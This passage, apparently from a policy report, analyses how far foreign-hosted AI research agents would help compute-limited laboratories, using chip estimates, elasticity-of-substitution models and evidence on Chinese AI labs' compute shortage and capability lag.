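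A laboratory would probably find a use for any chips it freed. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell 59.2 percent in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. OpenAI concluded that compute will shift to other uses when new controls restrict one. A small laboratory with a queue of experiments would have even more reason to use its spare chips.

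### How many chips hosting spares

The number of chips that a group of agents needs is:

chips = agents × tokens per agent per day ÷ (86,400 × tokens per chip per second)

A day has 86,400 seconds. "Tokens" here means tokens the agents write. Reading also uses chip time, so it lowers the number of tokens each chip can write per second.

METR's tests give an idea of how many tokens a busy agent writes. In a five-day run that cost the full $10,000, the share spent on tokens comes to $200 to $600 a day, with a midpoint of $400. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol writes. Assuming writing makes up 30 percent of the $400, each agent writes 4 million tokens a day. The rest pays for reading, since an agent repeatedly goes back over its code, instructions and earlier results.

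Chip speed is the most uncertain input. By a standard approximation, writing a token takes two operations per parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an H100 sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second could in theory write 2,000 tokens a second. Real systems usually fall well short because chips spend much of their time reading the model and the agent's context from memory. The calculation therefore assumes 300 tokens a second, with 100 and 1,000 as alternatives.

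The number of agents matters just as much. The table uses three cases for a laboratory with 50 researchers. In the first, the researchers direct about 50 agents running continuously, which matches OpenAI's average ratio of agent work to human work. In the second, each researcher uses as many tokens as the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers, who each use more than $7,000 worth a day. That would be enough for the laboratory to run roughly 900 agents at $400 a day each. The third is the contract for 5,000 agents. The percentages are shares of the laboratory's 2,000 chips.

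| Agents | 1,000 tokens per chip per second | 300 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 chips (0.1%) | 8 chips (0.4%) | 23 chips (1%) |
| 900 | 42 chips (2%) | 139 chips (7%) | 417 chips (21%) |
| 5,000 | 231 chips (12%) | 772 chips (39%) | 2,315 chips (116%) |

With 50 agents, foreign hosting frees almost none of the laboratory's own compute. With 900 agents and the middle estimate for chip speed, hosting would let the laboratory run 125 trials a day instead of 116. Hosting makes a big difference only under the largest contract. If the laboratory ran 5,000 agents at home at 300 tokens per chip per second, it could run 77 trials a day, so hosting would allow about 60 percent more.

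At 100 tokens per chip per second, 5,000 agents would need more chips than the laboratory has. It might instead run about 860 agents on 400 chips and use the other 1,600 for experiments. Having 5,000 agents hosted abroad would free those 400 chips, giving the laboratory nearly six times as many agents but only 25 percent more experiments.

These results also explain why agents could use a small share of a leading developer's computing power but a large share of a recipient's. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. Under the same middle estimates, they would need about 4,600 H100s, more than twice the example laboratory's whole cluster. If a developer had 100,000 H100s, to take an illustrative figure, these agents would use less than 5 percent of them.

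Growth in token use favors foreign hosting as long as people can direct more agents. Another 22-fold increase, like the one OpenAI reported over six months, would take a laboratory from the 50-agent case past the 900-agent case. More efficient software favors running agents domestically. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol itself made several of the improvements that let the company get more output from the same hardware. If similar improvements reach models that a recipient can run on its own chips, each agent will need fewer of them.

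The price of the agents may limit a recipient before the number of chips does. At $400 a day each, 5,000 agents would cost $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. Assuming H100s rent for $2.50 an hour, the laboratory's entire cluster costs about $44 million a year. A laboratory that could buy chips freely would be unlikely to spend 17 times the cost of its cluster on hosted labor. The largest contract makes sense mainly for a recipient that has plenty of money but can't get more chips, or one that gets a large discount, perhaps through an agreement between governments. The 50-agent contract would cost about $7 million a year, which is much easier to justify.

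Using a smaller model than Sol could reduce the cost. GPT-5.6 Terra costs half as much per token as Sol and scored higher on OpenAI's NanoGPT evaluation, at 14.5 percent. Luna, the smallest of the three, costs a fifth as much as Sol but scored only 1.66 percent.

### Running an open-weight model at home

A recipient that can't get hosted agents can still download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. The benefit of hosting is therefore the chips it spares plus any difference in quality between the hosted model and the best open one.

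Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top closed model led the top open-weight model by 3.3 percent, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. The comparison uses Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its scores work like chess ratings, so a percentage difference is hard to interpret. Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and DeepSeek's scored 1,424. By the usual rating formula, people would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 61 percent of the time.

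The gap between models could be larger in research than in conversation, because a small difference in error rate matters little in a single answer but adds up over a task with hundreds of steps. If one model gets 99.5 percent of steps right and another gets 99 percent, and neither corrects its mistakes, the first completes a 200-step task 37 percent of the time and the second only 13 percent. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect.

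Cunningham and colleagues compare quality with quantity by defining effective AI labor as K × C^γ, where K is inference compute, C is capability, and γ measures how much an increase in capability is worth. They define C as e^ECI, where ECI is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Published estimates of γ are about 0.15 to 0.3, so each additional point on the index makes the same amount of inference worth 16 to 35 percent more.

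Suppose the hosted model is five points ahead of the best open one. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. A five-point lead would make each unit of hosted inference worth 2.1 to 4.5 units from the open model. If both models use the same compute per token, the laboratory would need roughly 300 to 620 of its own chips (15 to 31 percent of its cluster) instead of 139 to match 900 hosted agents.

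In this example, the difference in quality is worth more than the chips that hosting frees directly. But the estimates behind γ are old and come from two studies that used different tasks and models. An open model that uses fewer parameters per token would also need fewer chips, perhaps few enough to cancel much of the hosted model's advantage.

Tadepalli objects to this kind of conversion in principle. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, he argues, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his own model, a weaker AI can do fewer tasks, and extra copies don't help with the rest. If the open model can do 50 percent of research tasks and the hosted one 70 percent, 5,000 hosted agents raise the laboratory's research capacity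 16-fold, while 5,000 copies of the open model raise it 5.5-fold, and no number of additional copies would close the gap.

The open model may be good enough for tasks that both models can do. A laboratory could use it to run routine tests, watch training runs and repair simple faults, and pay for hosted agents only when a problem is difficult. This would also hide some of the laboratory's work from the provider and leave the laboratory with a few working agents if the provider ended the service.

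A laboratory that hosts even a few agents itself needs a minimum number of chips, because the model has to fit in their memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the laboratory would need at least 13 of them, even for the 50 agents whose work would otherwise require only eight. A cluster of 2,000 chips would lose less than 1% of its capacity for experiments, but a university group with 64 chips would lose a fifth.

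## How far research labor can replace experiments

The value of hosted labor depends on how far it can replace experiments that the recipient's cluster has no room for. The production formula in Forethought's note describes this trade-off. Written with σ, the elasticity of substitution, and with the weight a on labor, it is:

R = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, L is the combined research labor of people and agents, and E is experimental compute. Each is measured as a multiple of its starting level, so all three start at 1. If a is 0.41, 1 percent more labor at that starting point raises output by 0.41 percent.

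When σ is close to 0, output is roughly the smaller of L and E, and extra agents add almost nothing once the cluster is full. At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1−a), and each doubling of labor raises output by the same percentage. When σ is above 1, a laboratory with enough labor could make progress with no experiments at all. Hardly anyone believes this is possible in AI research, so an estimate of σ above 1 can only hold over a limited range.

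Output in this sense is not quite the same as the pace of progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model the pace of progress as proportional to R^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5, a laboratory would have to quadruple R to double its pace. The pace also depends on how good the existing algorithms are, since each advance can make the next one easier or harder to find.

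### Two estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made what they call a first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected figures for 2014 to 2024 on headcount, pay, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu's method uses companies' responses to prices and assumes that each company does its research as cheaply as possible. They fitted a line relating the logarithm of the ratio of pay to compute prices to the logarithm of the ratio of compute to employees. The slope of the line is their estimate of σ.

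Two models give different estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. The compute model uses the formula unchanged and gives σ = 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. The frontier-experiments model gives σ = −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

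The frontier-experiments model differs in what it counts as an experiment. As a company's best models grow, a trial that tells it something useful about them may have to grow too. The model therefore replaces compute with the number of trials near full size that a laboratory can afford:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x accounts for extrapolation from small trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. The value of x doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as x stays constant.

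The same purchases can support both results. Suppose, for example, that the price of compute falls by 90 percent, pay stays the same, and a laboratory responds by using 20 times as much compute per researcher. This implies an elasticity of about 1.3, because use grew by a larger factor than the price fell. If the laboratory's full-sized models also grew 50-fold over the same period, a trial near full size now costs five times as much as before, and the laboratory runs only 40 percent as many per researcher. Measured in these trials, its purchases imply an elasticity of about 0.6.

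In the real data, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout. Judged by the price of compute, this looks like companies replacing labor with compute, but judged by the cost of a near-frontier experiment, it looks like labor could not easily replace experiments.

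Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ in the compute model | σ in the frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices recalculated | 0.89 | −0.13 |

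They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the last row is an exception. Its value of 0.89 is below 1, which would make labor and compute mild complements.

That row came out of an exchange with readers of an early version. If better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, as Forethought argues, then research compute has become cheaper even faster than chip prices suggest, and the companies' purchases responded less to price than they first appeared to. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Optimists about hosted agents often rely on better algorithms getting more research out of a fixed supply of chips, but if they are right about that, the strongest statistical evidence that labor can replace compute largely disappears.

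### Problems with the data

The figures for research compute are the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu had no such figures for other companies or years, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

In the compute model, this causes no problem as long as the true ratio was constant. In the frontier-experiments model, it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Headcount is then the only quantity in the data that can respond to prices, and AI companies have hired quickly for many reasons unrelated to chip prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

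The ratio also conflicts with Josh You's estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The two sources probably define research and training compute differently. One reader calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 together at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that an error of this kind does not change σ in the compute model if the error is unrelated to prices, but nobody has shown whether it is.

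The other inputs also involve guesswork. The headcounts include operations and product staff. The best pay data come from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, but cover OpenAI only until 2018. For the rest, the authors used job advertisements, salary websites and the like. They took compute prices from cloud rental rates and partly guessed which chips each company used. They also treated all labor as the same. This is a serious limitation for hosted agents, which may be faster than people at some tasks and worse at others.

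A more basic objection is that the companies may not have been minimizing the cost of research. One commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times as much output from twice as many researchers but only 1.18 times as much from twice as many chips. Yet the company spends more on chips, perhaps because it can't train new staff fast enough, because investors supply chips as part of a deal, or because it wants them for customers or future research. In any of these cases, its purchases would be weak evidence of how well labor replaces compute.

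Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the compute model. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but doing so lowered it from 2.58 to about 0. This doesn't prove the frontier-experiments model right, since both models could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later described the findings as inconclusive.

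For a recipient, the choice between the models depends largely on whether results from small trials carry over to large AI models. It also depends on the recipient's goal, because a laboratory needs ever larger trials to keep up with the leaders but not to reach a fixed level of capability.

### The manufacturing comparison

Epoch AI borrowed the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), a working paper that found the figure had been stable since 1970. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would stop software-driven progress before AI became ten times as efficient. Forethought could not tell how Epoch AI had arrived at that limit.

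The published version of the study is less favorable to hosted labor. Oberfield and Raval (2021) put the elasticity (σ) at 0.5 to 0.7 and found that it had declined slightly since 1970. At σ = 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited labor could at most double output. With labor's weight at 0.41, output could reach at most 1.7 times its starting level at σ = 0.5 and 3.4 times at σ = 0.7.

Forethought objects to relying on factory data, and Oberfield and Raval's method suggests another reason for caution. Their estimate combines changes in individual plants' mix of labor and capital with shifts in production between plants that use a lot of capital and plants that use little. The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole therefore depends partly on how much its plants differ.

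A laboratory could do the same with its research projects. Suppose every project needs a fixed number of chips per researcher, so that labor cannot replace compute within any of them. The laboratory could still respond to a large supply of agents by moving from new model architectures, which need large training runs, to faster inference software, which needs only short tests. Its overall elasticity of substitution between labor and compute would then be above 0. A state that wanted one specific capability would have less freedom to switch projects.

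Oberfield and Raval also reported in 2014 that the elasticity was substantially higher in less-developed countries. This is a reason not to assume that 0.7 applies everywhere, although a recipient of hosted agents isn't comparable to a developing economy.

Forethought gives a range for economic estimates that corresponds to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87, well below the compute model's 2.58. Judging only from the rest of the economy, one would expect labor and experiments to be complements in AI research too.

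The guesses of the five AI researchers Forethought interviewed provide a rough check. With a = 0.41 and 900 times the labor, the formula gives their range of 2 to 20 times the pace if σ is between about 0.57 and 1.04. Their guesses therefore imply a σ near the economic estimates and well away from both of Whitfill and Wu's main results.

### Ten times the labor for one laboratory

The following illustrative example shows the effect of σ, using a weight based on real spending. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1,000 million on research compute, so salaries made up 41 percent of the total. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1 percent. This gives a = 0.41. The example laboratory's cluster costs about $44 million a year, so the laboratory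 would split its spending the same way if each of its 50 researchers cost about $610,000 a year.

Suppose hosted agents raise the laboratory's research labor to ten times its original level. This lies between the 5.5-fold and 16-fold increases that Tadepalli's formula gives for 5,000 agents able to do 50 or 70 percent of research tasks. The laboratory keeps its whole cluster for experiments, so E stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

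R = 1 ÷ (0.41/10 + 0.59/1) = 1.58

Suppose the laboratory instead got the same labor by running the agents on 30 percent of its own chips. E would then fall to 0.7. The table shows output in both cases as a multiple of the laboratory's output without agents.

| Elasticity of substitution | Hosted agents | The same agents at home |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
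| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

At σ = 2, the agents are valuable wherever they run, and hosting them abroad adds only 11 percent to what the laboratory could achieve by running them on its own chips. At σ = 0.5, the agents are worth much less, but hosting adds 40 percent because the chips it spares matter more.

The right-hand column overstates the benefit of hosting at low elasticities, because a sensible recipient would run fewer agents at home. If each agent needs the same number of chips, the recipient does best at σ = 0.5 by running about a third of them on 10 percent of the cluster. This gives about four times the original labor and raises output to 1.32 instead of 1.13, so hosting would add only 20 percent. With σ near 0, the recipient would run no agents and lose nothing. At σ = 1, using 30 percent of the cluster is close to the best choice.

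The 30 percent figure is also only an assumption. The earlier middle estimates were 7 percent of the cluster for 900 agents and 39 percent for 5,000.

The weight a matters almost as much as the elasticity σ and is nearly as uncertain. If You's split applies to the roughly $4 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and training compute, then $3.6 billion went to experiments and a falls to 0.16. Ten times the labor would then multiply output by only 1.8 at σ = 2 and 1.2 at σ = 0.5. The commenter's guess about Anthropic implies a higher a of about 0.71, which would raise those multipliers to 6.4 and 2.8.

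For a laboratory under export controls, a weight of 0.41 on research labor is probably too high. Spending shares measure an input's value only if the company can buy as much as it wants. A laboratory that can't get more chips would gain more from an extra chip than the chip costs, so compute should have a larger weight than its share of the budget.

### The gap between recipient and provider

A recipient that wants to catch up also has to consider how much agents help the provider. Suppose the two start with equal research labor, but the provider has eight times as much experimental compute. The table shows the provider's research output as a multiple of the recipient's when neither has agents, when agents give only the provider ten times the labor, and when they give both ten times the labor.

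| Elasticity of substitution | Neither has agents | Only the provider has agents | Both have agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If σ is 2, giving both sides ten times the labor cuts the provider's lead from 4.3 times the recipient's output to 2.5 times, because labor makes up for some of the recipient's missing chips. If σ is 1, the lead stays at 3.4 times. If σ is 0.5, the lead grows from 2.1 to 5.5 times, even though the recipient's output rises by 58 percent. The provider's output more than quadruples in this case because it previously had too few researchers to use all its chips well.

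This supports Anthropic's claim that AI labor turns an advantage in compute into an advantage in algorithms, but only if σ is below 1. Hosting also isn't necessarily what hurts the recipient, because a provider that has research agents will use them whether or not it sells access. If the provider hosts its agents for the recipient instead of keeping them to itself, the gap narrows from 8.7 to 5.5 at σ = 0.5 and from 8.8 to 2.5 at σ = 2. Hosting leaves the gap unchanged only when σ is near 0.

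The relevant comparison for deciding whether to sell access is between selling and refusing. In the table, selling always helps the recipient unless labor can't replace experiments at all. A policymaker who instead compares the future with the present may see a growing lead and conclude that selling is harmless.

The calculation gives the recipient a labor weight of 0.41, but that figure comes from OpenAI, which is much more like the provider. If 0.41 is instead the right weight for the provider, the recipient starts with an eighth of the compute for which the formula was calibrated. At σ = 0.5, its researchers would already lack compute for experiments, and ten times the labor would raise its output by only 8 percent. If the provider also had ten times the labor, its lead in output would grow from a factor of 5.1 to 7.5. At σ = 2, the same increase in labor would multiply the recipient's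 output by 5.9, and the provider's lead would shrink from a factor of 2.6 to 1.6.

The direction of the change is the same with either starting point, but the recipient's gain at σ = 0.5 ranges from 8 to 58 percent. Estimating how much hosted agents are worth therefore requires knowing both σ and how short of experiments the recipient's researchers already are. The recipient may know the extent of that shortage much better than any outside analyst.

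### How researchers could measure it

Because the evidence from prices and purchases is so unclear, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have argued for experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves AI software. They also want to test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help decide between the compute model and the frontier-experiments model. They acknowledge that testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one of those models, so few organizations could do it.

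Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of both research labor and experimental compute. They expect this to be expensive and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labor instead of human labor. For hosted agents, the cheaper version would be the better test because it would measure the labor a recipient is considering buying.

A laboratory could run the test by giving some teams ten times as many agents as others while keeping the number of chips per team the same. Assuming a weight of 0.41, σ would be about 0.5 if the teams with more agents made 1.6 times as much progress as the others, and about 1 if they made 2.6 times as much. Repeating the test with twice the chips per team would give a separate estimate of the weight.

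Research results vary a lot by chance, so the test would need many teams. If chance typically makes a team's progress double or half the average, a standard statistical test would need about 32 teams in each group to tell these two results apart reliably. The example laboratory, with 50 researchers, couldn't form that many teams. A leading developer could, but its teams share code and ideas, which would reduce the difference between the groups. A trial lasting a few weeks would also miss gains that appear only after teams reorganize their work around plentiful labor.

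The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make if only their number of researchers doubled, if only their compute doubled, and if both doubled.

Under the production formula, labor and compute are complements if the gain from doubling both is greater than the product of the gains from doubling each alone, and substitutes if it is smaller. For example, if a manager answers 1.2 for doubling researchers, 1.4 for doubling compute and 1.8 for doubling both, the product is 1.68. This is less than 1.8, so labor and compute are complements. The comparison works even if research has diminishing returns overall.

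However, doubling is too small a change to reveal much. With a = 0.41, twice the labor multiplies output by 1.26 at σ = 0.5, 1.33 at σ = 1 and 1.37 at σ = 2. Few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish these values. Ten times the labor gives 1.58, 2.57 and 3.56, which are much further apart. A survey about hosted agents should therefore ask about a tenfold or hundredfold increase, even though managers have less experience with changes that large.

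It would be especially useful to ask managers at laboratories short of chips, because nearly all the data behind the current estimates come from companies that could buy more compute when they wanted it. A recipient needs to know what labor is worth when it can't buy more compute.

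## What developers short of compute have achieved

Chinese AI laboratories are the closest real case of developers that cannot buy all the compute they want. Unlike a recipient of hosted agents, they employ many skilled researchers, have strong models of their own that they can run as agents, and rent foreign chips in addition to those they have at home. No agreement supplies them with thousands of hosted agents, although their engineers use American coding agents individually, despite the providers' bans. Their record is therefore better evidence of how much a shortage of compute holds developers back than of how much hosted labor can make up for it.

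### How much less compute they have

In spring 2026, a group of writers, researchers and investors visited 14 AI and robotics organizations in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. In *Inside the Chinese AI labs* (2026), two of the visitors, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, estimate that the United States had about three times as much usable AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026.

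Chinese developers also need chips to serve a great many users. Azhar and Petrovic guess that about half of Chinese compute runs finished models, which would leave Chinese laboratories at the end of 2025 with roughly the training compute that American ones had in mid-2023. They estimate that China used about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, or around 300 trillion a day, more than twice as many as the main American and European suppliers. But according to an editor's note in the Chinese edition, the official count had only just passed 140 trillion a day in March. If the official count is right, Chinese laboratories may have more chips left for training than Azhar and Petrovic assume.

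The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates a 16-fold gap in compute between the leading American and Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The estimate includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It is compatible with the figure for the two countries because China divides its compute among more developers. Even Meituan, a food delivery company, trains its own large models.

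Chinese companies get American chips mainly by renting them, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server, slightly more than the example laboratory's whole cluster.

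Chinese AI start-ups are also short of money. They raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States, according to Azhar and Petrovic. Chan told Congress that both export controls and limited capital keep Chinese start-ups short of compute. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. At $400 per agent per day, 5,000 hosted agents would cost about seven times that over a year, so even a willing provider might not have found a Chinese start-up that could pay.

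### How far behind their models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then looked for American models of similar ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

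On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. It trails most on tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On public problems modeled on a mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many laboratories buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, which could produce this pattern.

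CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method on a newer Chinese model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. The table compares these estimates with one from Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Models compared | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 16 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
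| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | Same method, updated tests | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Leading Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV in July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | Release dates of closed models that perform comparably | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

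Epoch AI also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. That figure groups models by openness rather than country, so it does not update the seven-month estimate.

A single figure also hides large differences between skills. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in Arena's tests of front-end coding, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind in cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models got through 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, K3 never gained full control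 of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

These estimates are based mostly on release dates. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so it suggests adding about two months to the lag.

### Why the gap is not larger

Azhar and Petrovic would expect Chinese models to be at least two years behind, because the laboratories' training compute is about two years behind. But they found a lag of six to eight months, and concluded that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

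That calculation assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant, but algorithms improve everywhere. A laboratory using 2025's methods should do much better than one that had the same compute in 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, two years of ordinary progress makes training nine times as efficient, which is more than the whole four- to sevenfold gain.

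A fairer prediction assumes that everyone knows the same algorithms and differs only in compute. If capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, the expected lag in years is:

lag = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the annual growth factor of the leaders' training compute multiplied by that of efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 13.5. An eightfold compute gap then gives a lag of about 10 months, and a 16-fold gap gives about 13. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the lags fall to about 7 and 9 months.

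The measured lag of six to eight months is close to the low end of these predictions, which run from about 7 to 13 months. Chinese laboratories may therefore have made up for several months' worth of missing compute, or for almost none. However, the calculation assumes they know the leaders' methods, many of which are secret. A developer without their skill would be much further behind.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress also expects a lag of about 13 months from compute alone and estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Better engineering and help from American coding agents seem likely to have shortened the lag too, although distillation would account for the entire difference between the expected and measured lags if the estimate were exact. There is little evidence behind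 the estimate, and if it is two or three months too high, both could have contributed.

ChinaTalk argues that followers also gain by buying training material later. American laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, and suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers at a lower price a few months later. If the price falls by 90 percent, a follower can get the same material and spend the savings on compute.

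Chinese laboratories have also made advances in efficiency. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced a way to compress the memory a model needs for the text it is working on, cutting that memory by over 93 percent. Within about a year, Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group had adopted it. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), says Chinese laboratories found such methods because they had less compute.

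An efficient method closes the gap with the leading laboratories only if they don't use it too. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can copy them. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover improvements faster, and adds that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments.

### What researchers in the laboratories report

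Every laboratory that Azhar and Petrovic visited told them that a shortage of compute made it run fewer experiments and train smaller models. Lambert, who was on the same trip, reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a lack of Nvidia chips limits everyone's progress and that the laboratories would buy more if they could. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reaches the same conclusion. These accounts all come from one group tour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

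American researchers also complain about a lack of compute. Extra engineers or agents would make a laboratory's shortage more noticeable, because they would produce more ideas to test. Coding agents could therefore have helped a great deal despite the complaints about chips. The complaints suggest that the laboratories would now gain more from extra chips than from extra labor, but they don't show how much labor has already contributed.

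Chinese chips relieve only part of the shortage. Lambert heard good reports of Huawei's chips for running models, but researchers still preferred Nvidia's for training. After studying 1,604 Chinese job advertisements, Epoch AI (2026) likewise guessed that laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Exceptions include an image generator that Zhipu says it trained entirely on domestic chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

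The shortage also seems to affect which improvements are worth adopting. According to Azhar and Petrovic, several laboratories adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20 percent. The best agent in METR's NanoGPT test gained about 1.5 percent on code that people had already tuned, far below that threshold. Agents could combine ten gains of 2 percent into one change worth 22 percent, but if the combination failed, the laboratory would need more trials to find out why.

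People do most of the work, and Lambert found that students make up a large share of the core staff at all the laboratories. Interconnected (2026), by another member of the group, describes one- or two-year internships in which PhD students have full access to data and computing and run their own experiments. A recipient without as many young researchers would have more to gain from hosted agents but fewer people to direct them.

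Some of these researchers' work would suit agents well, such as building reinforcement learning environments. Lambert reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories spend a lot of time building these environments themselves because the laboratories consider the training data sold in China poor.

Developers short of compute already use foreign agents for some of their work. All the researchers who discussed their tools with Lambert mentioned building with Claude. Some also used Kimi's or Zhipu's tools, and surprisingly few mentioned Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians who used Claude Code to build their laboratories' models.

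These accounts are the best direct evidence that foreign-hosted agents help developers short of compute build competing models, but none gives the number of agents, the tokens they used or their share of the work. An engineer who uses Claude Code to write a data-loading program would say that they build with Claude, and so would one who runs 50 agents day and night.

Visitors may also get a flattering picture. In a comment on Lambert's report, an employee of one of the laboratories disputed his impression that the laboratories get along well, and said people may not have wanted to show their rivalries to a visitor. They would have had at least as much reason to avoid discussing distillation or rented chips.

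Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which add evidence that does not depend on what hosts tell visitors. As reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, it found researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, often to produce training data for smaller Chinese models. The documents are therefore better evidence of distillation than of agents doing research.

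### The delays of autumn 2026

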